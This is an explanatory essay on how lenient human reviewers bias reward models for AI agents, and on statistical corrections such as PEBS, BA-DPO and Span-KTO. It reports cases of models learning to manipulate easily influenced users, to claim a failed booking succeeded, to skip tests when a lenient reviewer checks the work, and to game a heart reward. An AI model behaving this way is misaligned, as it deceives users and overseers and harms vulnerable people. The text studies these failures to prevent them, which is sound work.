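Other AI judges are too harsh, and an update can change how strict they are. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 judges score 977 Brazilian student essays on a scale of 0 to 1,000. Their scores correlated similarly with human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56, but their averages differed by up to 219 points. Updating a model to its next version shifted its average by up to 133 points. Asking the same judge several times made its scores more consistent but not more accurate. Correcting a judge's scores using 30 to 100 human-scored essays removed most of the error that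 such a correction could remove, though judges still disagreed about individual essays. Rescoring the same 20 essays after each update detected four of the five shifts.

A biased AI judge can still reduce the human work an audit needs if it supplies the prediction and people supply the reference. The company would have the judge score every output in the log, have people re-review a random sample, and use prediction-powered inference to remove the judge's average error. A judge that tracked quality better than L's approvals do would save more human work. However, correcting the average does not correct the scores of individual outputs. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the judge misstated the overall rate by only 4 points because its 8 false positives and 16 false negatives partly cancelled.

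## Training on approvals and correcting the reward

An audit can show a developer how lenient L and S are, but a reward model trained on their approvals usually gets the task and the output without the reviewer's name. The input often includes details such as the repository, programming language, hour or ticket type. If these details help predict who reviewed an output, the reward model can learn the reviewers' leniency from them.

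### How other details stand in for the reviewer

A reward model fitted to yes/no labels learns the average approval rate among outputs that look alike to it:

r(x, y) = Σⱼ P(j | x, y) · Pⱼ(approve | x, y)

Here *x* is the task with its context, *y* is the output, and P(j | x, y) is the chance that reviewer *j* reviewed it. Suppose L reviews 90% of the changes in Python and 10% of those in Java, S reviews the rest, and 60% of the changes in each language are good. L approves 81% of changes with this mix of quality and S approves 52%, so the approval rate is 78.1% for Python and 54.9% for Java. The reward model will score Python changes about 23 points higher than Java changes of the same quality. Deleting the language field wouldn't help, because the language is obvious from the code.

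As with routing, the harm depends on whether the trained model can influence the detail. An agent that can choose the language for a new script would learn to choose Python. A support agent that sets the category of its own tickets could learn to file hard cases under categories that lenient staff handle. An agent that decides when to open a pull request could learn to wait for a lenient colleague's shift.

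Details that the model can't influence still matter when a developer uses scores to select training examples. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a series of social chat models built on Llama 3.1. The developers trained classifiers to predict user reactions, such as a thumbs-up or a further message within ten minutes, and used two of them to help select examples. They generated several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score if that score reached a fixed threshold.

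Picking the best of several answers to one prompt removes any bonus specific to that prompt, but the threshold brings it back. If a company used this procedure on code with a threshold of 70%, a change with an even chance of being good would score 77.5% in L's repository and 45% in S's. The company would keep the first and drop the second, and the model would then learn mostly from work in L's repository.

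A developer can test for inputs that stand in for the reviewer's identity by training a second model to predict the reviewer from the reward model's inputs. If its predictions are accurate, the reward model could be using the same information. The developer can also change only the repository name and score the output again to see whether the name itself affects the reward.

A model can also learn from the occasion on which people approve, as well as from what they approve of. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), the reward came partly from a model that predicted whether users would react with a heart. Messages that had received hearts often contained a phrase like "bye, sending love!". The share of responses containing "bye" was 0.72% before this training, 2.0% after a moderate version and 2.8% after an aggressive one. The aggressively trained model sometimes said goodbye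 repeatedly. People may be warmer at the end of a friendly conversation, in which case a heart is weak evidence of the last message's quality. Trying several weights for the heart reward limited the problem but didn't eliminate it.

### Models that adapt to easily pleased users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can learn to treat easily influenced users differently. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, mostly played by another copy of the same model. They used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from individual ratings and doesn't need comparisons between two answers.

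In one set of conversations, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Some users, called "gameable", rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them. Each user's background description contained hints about whether the person was gullible or independent, but didn't label anyone as gameable. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to recognise them from these hints and encourage them, while giving most other users appropriate advice.

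Scores on standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity often did not get substantially worse. Mixing safety examples into training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, although it improved the model's results on safety tests. Filtering out problematic conversations with an AI judge worked somewhat better, but sometimes led the model to manipulate more subtly.

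These users rated harmful answers higher than good ones, which goes beyond leniency, since a person who approves everything gives the model no reason to prefer either. Williams and colleagues wrote the hints into the conversations and simulated all the ratings, so the experiment shows that such targeting can emerge but not how often it does in real products.

Ordinary leniency can still change behaviour if doing good work also lowers the model's reward in some way. Suppose an agent can test its code before submitting, which raises the share of good changes from 60% to 90%. The developer deducts 0.15 from the reward because testing takes extra time. Testing then raises the approval rate by 30 percentage points multiplied by the reviewer's discrimination.

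| Reviewer | Gain in approval | Net gain from testing |
|---|---|---|
| S | 0.21 | +0.06 |
| L | 0.105 | −0.045 |
| Rubber-stamper | 0 | −0.15 |

An agent that can tell whose repository it is working in will learn to test its code in S's repository and skip the tests in L's, although L would never knowingly reward skipping them.

In another experiment by Williams and colleagues, the chatbot's behavior affected all users, because none of them could see what it had done. The chatbot tried to book a ticket, and the booking tool returned an error. Users tended to give a thumbs-down when the chatbot mentioned the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to discourage the user from travelling. A reviewer who can't see whether an agent ran its tests could reward the same kind of false report.

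### When leniency cancels during training

Suppose the log-odds that reviewer *j* approves an output are q(x, y) + λⱼ, where q is quality and λⱼ is a constant leniency. If one reviewer compares two outputs, only the difference between them matters:

(q₁ + λⱼ) − (q₂ + λⱼ) = q₁ − q₂

Anything else the two outputs share, including the repository and the hour, also cancels. Liu and colleagues therefore suggest interpreting only the rankings that a reward model trained on comparisons produces, unless the developer fixes a zero point.

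The constant also cancels when one reviewer gives every sample for a prompt a numerical score and training subtracts the group's average, as in the method that Rad and colleagues analysed. If each score is quality plus λⱼ, subtracting the average removes λⱼ from every score.

With yes/no decisions, subtracting the average still prevents leniency from favouring one sample over another, but it doesn't make reviewers' decisions equally informative. Groups in which every sample gets the same answer provide no training signal. If each of eight samples has an even chance of being good, this happens in about 13% of L's groups, nearly always because L approved all eight, and in about 1% of S's.

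Approval logs rarely contain reviews of several versions of the same pull request. But a reward model trained on the log can score eight versions, and comparing those scores cancels any leniency the model has learned to associate with the repository. The comparison doesn't remove leniency associated with something that differs between the versions, such as their length or the files they touch.

Single yes/no labels include a reviewer's constant leniency, so a reward model trained on them learns it too. KTO has the same weakness because it compares each output with a reference point that isn't specific to the reviewer. *The Verification Horizon* uses a version in which that point is a running average over all the labelled work, so an output's credit isn't reduced when its reviewer is lenient.

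A developer might try to create comparisons by pairing an approved output with a rejected one for the same task. If reviewers *j* and *k* judged outputs 1 and 2, and only one output was approved, the odds that it was output 1 are

exp( q₁ − q₂ + λⱼ − λₖ )

Ruth's odds of approving a change are three times Omar's, so when each reviews one of two equally good changes and only one reviewer approves, that reviewer is Ruth in 75% of cases. A model trained on these pairs would learn to prefer whatever Ruth tends to review.

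Pairing two decisions by the same person removes the constant, and L's pairs are surprisingly reliable. When L approves only one output from a pair of one good and one bad, it is the good one 93% of the time, compared with 97% for S. L approves both outputs more often, so L's decisions yield fewer usable pairs. If L reviewed the bad output and S the good one, the approved output would be the good one only 73% of the time. Within-reviewer pairs don't help with a rubber-stamper, because when that reviewer approves only one output, it is the good one half the time. If the two outputs come from different tasks, pairing doesn't remove the difference in difficulty.

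### What each correction repairs

Four corrections are fairly easy to apply to a log of single decisions: adding reviewer identity to the reward model, subtracting a baseline for each reviewer, weighting labels by discrimination, and discarding silent approvals. The earlier example of two coding styles shows how much these corrections differ. In that example, an agent writes long and short changes equally often, and 60% of the long ones and 70% of the short ones are good. L reviews 80% of the long changes and 20% of the short ones, and S reviews the rest. The last row of the table uses error rates from an audit.

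| Reward | Long changes | Short changes | Lead of the better style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw approvals | 75.2% | 64.1% | −11.1 points |
| Reviewer in the model, averaged when scoring | 66.5% | 71.75% | +5.25 |
| Reviewer's average subtracted | −1.7 points | +1.7 points | +3.4 |
| Labels weighted by discrimination | 71.3% | 61.8% | −9.5 |
| Silent approvals discarded | 75.2% | 64.1% | −11.1 |
| Labels corrected with audited error rates | 60% | 70% | +10 |

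**Reviewer identity.** The developer trains the reward model with the reviewer's name as an input. To score a new output, the developer averages the predicted approval across all reviewers, using the same weights for every output. This removes the advantage of being sent to L. It doesn't improve the reviewers' discrimination, so the true gap of 10 points still shrinks to 5.25. Like any estimate of severity, it also needs reviewers whose work overlaps.

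**A baseline for each reviewer.** Subtracting each reviewer's average approval rate from that reviewer's decisions also puts the short changes ahead, but it removes some of the real difference in quality, as it did with Ruth and Omar. After this subtraction, a rubber-stamper's labels average to zero for both styles, so they no longer bias the reward. The occasional rejections still add noise, since someone who approves 95% of changes regardless of style gives a reward of 0.05 for each approval and −0.95 for each random rejection.

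If labels are weighted by reviewer discrimination, each of S's labels counts twice as much as one of L's, because S's discrimination is 0.70 and L's is 0.35. Long changes still score higher than short ones, because L approves more often and reviews more of the long changes. Weighting works better for rubber-stampers. If someone who approves 95% of changes, good or bad, replaced L, their weight would be zero. Only S's decisions would then count, with approval rates of 52% for long changes and 59% for short ones.

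Discarding silent approvals changes nothing in this example because L and S decided every case. In a log full of automatic closures, it would remove labels that contain no judgment, but it can't show what the silent people thought. In the earlier support example, evasive answers still looked better than direct ones after the company left out the silent customers.

A developer who knows a reviewer's T and F from an audit can replace each label (1 or 0) with (label − F)/(T − F). The corrected labels average to the share of good outputs, so they correct for both the leniency and the shrunken gap. For L, an approval becomes 1.14 and a rejection becomes −1.71. For a reviewer who approves 95% of good outputs and 90% of bad ones, the values are 2 and −18, which makes individual training updates extremely noisy. Any error in the audit also carries over to the corrected labels.

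All these calculations assume that a reviewer's error rates are the same for both styles. If L skims long changes, the developer has to estimate L's error rates on long changes separately.

### PEBS and personal rating scales

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, corrects for the way each person uses a rating scale. PRISM, the main dataset, contains ratings from 0 to 100 that people in 75 countries gave to answers from AI models. Raj first trained one reward model on everyone's preferences, then fitted a straight line for each rater:

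rating = αⱼ · r + βⱼ + error

The offset βⱼ is higher for generous raters. The slope αⱼ is how far a person's ratings move when the reward model's score *r* changes by one unit. PEBS shrinks both towards the average of all raters, more strongly for people with few ratings, and doesn't change the reward model.

Raj tested the predictions on ratings from 1,394 people, using only ratings left out of the fitting. The error measure is the root mean squared error, a typical distance between predicted and actual ratings that gives extra weight to large misses.

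| Method | Error on the 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| One line for everyone | 25.52 |
| A separate line for each person, without shrinkage | 23.73 |
| PEBS | 23.33 |

PEBS reduced the error by 8.58% compared with using one line for all raters (95% confidence interval 7.59% to 9.42%). When Raj fitted the lines to earlier ratings and predicted later ones, the reduction was 7.55%, so the raters' habits were fairly stable over the period.

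Most of the improvement came from the offsets, which account for how generous each person's ratings are. Adjusting only the offsets reduced the error by 7.46%, while adjusting only the slopes reduced it by 0.74%. The gain from the offsets appeared even when Raj scrambled the reward model's scores, because a person's average rating helps to predict their next rating regardless of the answer.

PEBS didn't change how often the model picked the answer that a person preferred, which was 68.34% with and without it. PEBS adjusts scores using a straight line for each rater, and a line with a positive slope keeps scores in the same order. One of the 1,394 raters had a slightly negative slope, but this didn't alter the result.

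Subtracting rater offsets can change the order of two answers when different people rated them. Suppose a generous rater, whose offset is 15 points above average, gives one answer 75, and a harsh rater, whose offset is 15 points below average, gives another 60. If the raters have equal slopes, subtracting the offsets changes the scores to 60 and 75, so the second answer now ranks higher. An approval log is closer to this case, since different reviewers judge different outputs.

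Changing the size of the scores can also affect training. In one experiment, training with the uncorrected reward broke down once the model had moved far enough from its starting point, but training with the PEBS reward did not. Raj also used corrected rewards to relabel preference pairs and trained new models on them. Accuracy on pairs from people outside the training set rose by 8.81 points for a Llama model in a single run and by an average of 12.90 points for a Mistral model over seven runs.

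PEBS increased the error in some other tests. Raj trained four base models to score the coherence of answers in a dataset called HelpSteer2, and fitted a line for each prompt instead of each rater. The error fell by about 42% with Phi-3-medium-14B, but rose by 171% with Llama-3-8B and by 110% with Yi-1.5-34B. The result for Mistral-Small-22B was too uncertain to count as a gain. When Raj trained the same models on how wordy the answers were, PEBS reduced the error on coherence by about 42% for all four. The failures therefore seem to depend on the combination of base model and training target. They don't contradict the results on PRISM, where PEBS also reduced the error with reward models from the Gemma and Llama families. But a developer should test the adjustment on the reward model they intend to use.

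PEBS also needs enough ratings from each rater. With about three, it did worse than using one line for everyone, but with five or more it did better. By Raj's count, the adjustment helped 71.9% of raters and hurt 28.1%. It is particularly risky for people with unusual habits and few ratings, because shrinkage pulls their estimates furthest towards the average.

The least encouraging result for approvals comes from MultiPref, a dataset of human preferences in ordered categories. A formula for predicting the gain had been accurate to within 0.2 points on four datasets of numerical ratings. On MultiPref, it predicted a gain of 17.96%, but the actual gain was 0.47%. Raj attributes the miss to the method's assumption that variation is continuous and bell-shaped. Yes/no approvals fit that assumption even less well, so a logistic model would be a more natural way to apply the idea to an approval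 log.

### BA-DPO and favoured features

Comparisons remove general leniency, but they don't remove a reviewer's taste for long answers or neat formatting. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, correct for such tastes in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. They add one term for each annotator (a person who labels training data):

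Pₖ(answer 1 preferred) = σ( r₁ − r₂ + θₖ(δ₁ − δ₂) )

Here δ is 1 if an answer has a feature the developer named in advance, such as being long, and 0 if it doesn't. θₖ measures how much annotator *k* favours that feature. If both answers have it, or neither does, the term disappears.

The term changes how much the model learns from each choice. Suppose θₖ is 1 and the model currently scores a long answer and a short one equally. Under ordinary DPO, the annotator's choice gets a weight of 0.5 either way. Under BA-DPO, it gets 0.27 if the annotator picks the long answer, because the annotator's taste partly explains that choice, and 0.73 if the annotator picks the short one.

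Ferrara and colleagues first tested this by ending answers with names that signalled a gender and an ethnicity, and simulating 60 annotators who mostly favoured certain names. Before training, a small model signed with a woman's name 49.8% of the time. DPO raised this to 96.4%, while BA-DPO with one θ shared by all annotators raised it only to 54.9%. Across two models, BA-DPO removed 81% to 95% of the shift that DPO caused in gender and ethnicity. The test favoured BA-DPO because the simulated annotators followed exactly the formula it assumes.

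They then used 30,847 judgments from 227 real annotators in MultiPref, with length as the named feature. DPO made the small model's answers 96 tokens longer on average, where a token is a word or part of one. BA-DPO removed about half of the increase for both this model and a larger one. The goal wasn't to remove all of it, since some of the increase may have been deserved because longer answers are sometimes better. A method designed for length removed 77% to 89%, but left the model favoring shorter answers in held-out comparisons. DPO barely changed how often the models used formatting, so the formatting test provides weaker evidence about BA-DPO.

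When annotators all share a preference, their choices can't show how much of it is bias. If every reviewer prefers long changes, long changes may be better, or the reviewers may all be wrong. Ferrara and colleagues prove that the choices determine only the differences between annotators, provided that their work overlaps, so the developer has to choose the shared level. By default, BA-DPO keeps the preferred feature about as common as it was before preference training, which also preserves any bias the model already had. Ferrara and colleagues suggest setting the level from the judgments of people known to be unbiased, which a gold audit could provide.

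Giving each annotator a separate θₖ produced almost the same trained model as one shared θ. Ferrara and colleagues explain that the model has no information about who judged an answer, so it can learn only the average preference. This holds when annotators get their work at random, as they did in these datasets. In an approval log, the repository may indicate who the reviewer is, so the model could learn the preferences of each repository's reviewers. Separate θₖ values might therefore matter more for approvals than in these tests.

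Neither Raj nor Ferrara and colleagues tested their method on logged approvals. PEBS adjusts numerical ratings, and BA-DPO adjusts choices between two answers. To correct single yes/no decisions, a developer would need both a leniency constant and a term for the favoured feature, and would have to estimate them from fewer comparable judgments. BA-DPO also doesn't correct for features the developer didn't name.

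### Learning from engineers' replies

*The Verification Horizon* describes a pipeline that uses what people wrote instead of counting acceptances. The Qwen Team collected conversations between senior software engineers at its company and a coding assistant. An AI judge, Qwen-Plus, classified each of the engineers' replies as positive, negative or neutral towards the assistant's previous step. It had to cite the engineer's words and choose "neutral" when the meaning was unclear. "Okay, next let's test Scenario B" counts as neutral because the engineer has moved on without commenting on the result.

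The dataset contains 125,528 conversations. Excluding opening requests, 76.6% of the engineers' replies were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. Engineers usually continued with the next request when things went well and complained when they didn't. Counting every reply without a complaint as approval would give an approval rate of about 80%, mostly from neutral replies.

The judge separately records whether the engineer's reaction was fair. If an engineer blames the assistant because another program has locked a file, the judge marks the reply as negative and the reaction as unfair. The judge also marks undeserved approval as unfair. In one example from the judge's instructions, an engineer glances at a function's first line and writes "Looks fine", although the function would call itself forever. The reply counts as positive, but the instructions forbid using it as a good example.

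The judge called 98.9% of the engineers' evaluations reasonable and flagged about 0.8% of the negative ones as unfair. But the Qwen Team removed long tool outputs from the conversations and summarised the tool calls, so the judge would often have had little evidence that an approved change was broken. Sun and colleagues found that AI judges tend to accept false claims of success, which is another reason to doubt that this judge caught most undeserved approvals.

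The Qwen Team compared three ways of training on these conversations:

- **Supervised fine-tuning** teaches the model to imitate all of the assistant's work and ignores the labels.
- **Reweighted fine-tuning** also imitates everything, but gives positive steps a weight of 1.2, neutral ones 1.0 and negative ones 0.8.
- **Span-KTO** makes positive steps more likely and negative steps less likely, and imitates the neutral ones.

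On SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software problems that METR also used, supervised fine-tuning scored 54.2%, reweighting scored about one point more, and Span-KTO scored 59.8%. On an internal set of coding problems, supervised fine-tuning scored 14.8% and Span-KTO scored 28.1%. These scores are more independent than the acceptance rate Cursor reported, because they don't depend on users' approval. The comparisons varied the training method and its weights, not the fairness label, so they don't show whether that label helped. The label probably made little difference, because so few replies were flagged as unfair.

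Discarding criticised work lowered the average score. In the reweighting experiments, the average across three sets of problems was 41.8% when negative steps had full weight, 44.4% at a weight of 0.8, 35.1% at 0.5 and 37.2% at zero. Steps that engineers rejected apparently still contained useful material, such as sensible searches through the code before a wrong edit.

The pipeline doesn't correct for differences between engineers. If a lenient engineer notices a fault and says nothing, the judge marks the reply as neutral, and Span-KTO trains the model to imitate the faulty step. A stricter colleague's complaint about the same fault would train the model to avoid it. Recording each engineer's identity would help a developer check whether some engineers let more faults pass without comment than others, but the developer would also need a second review of the work they didn't criticise.
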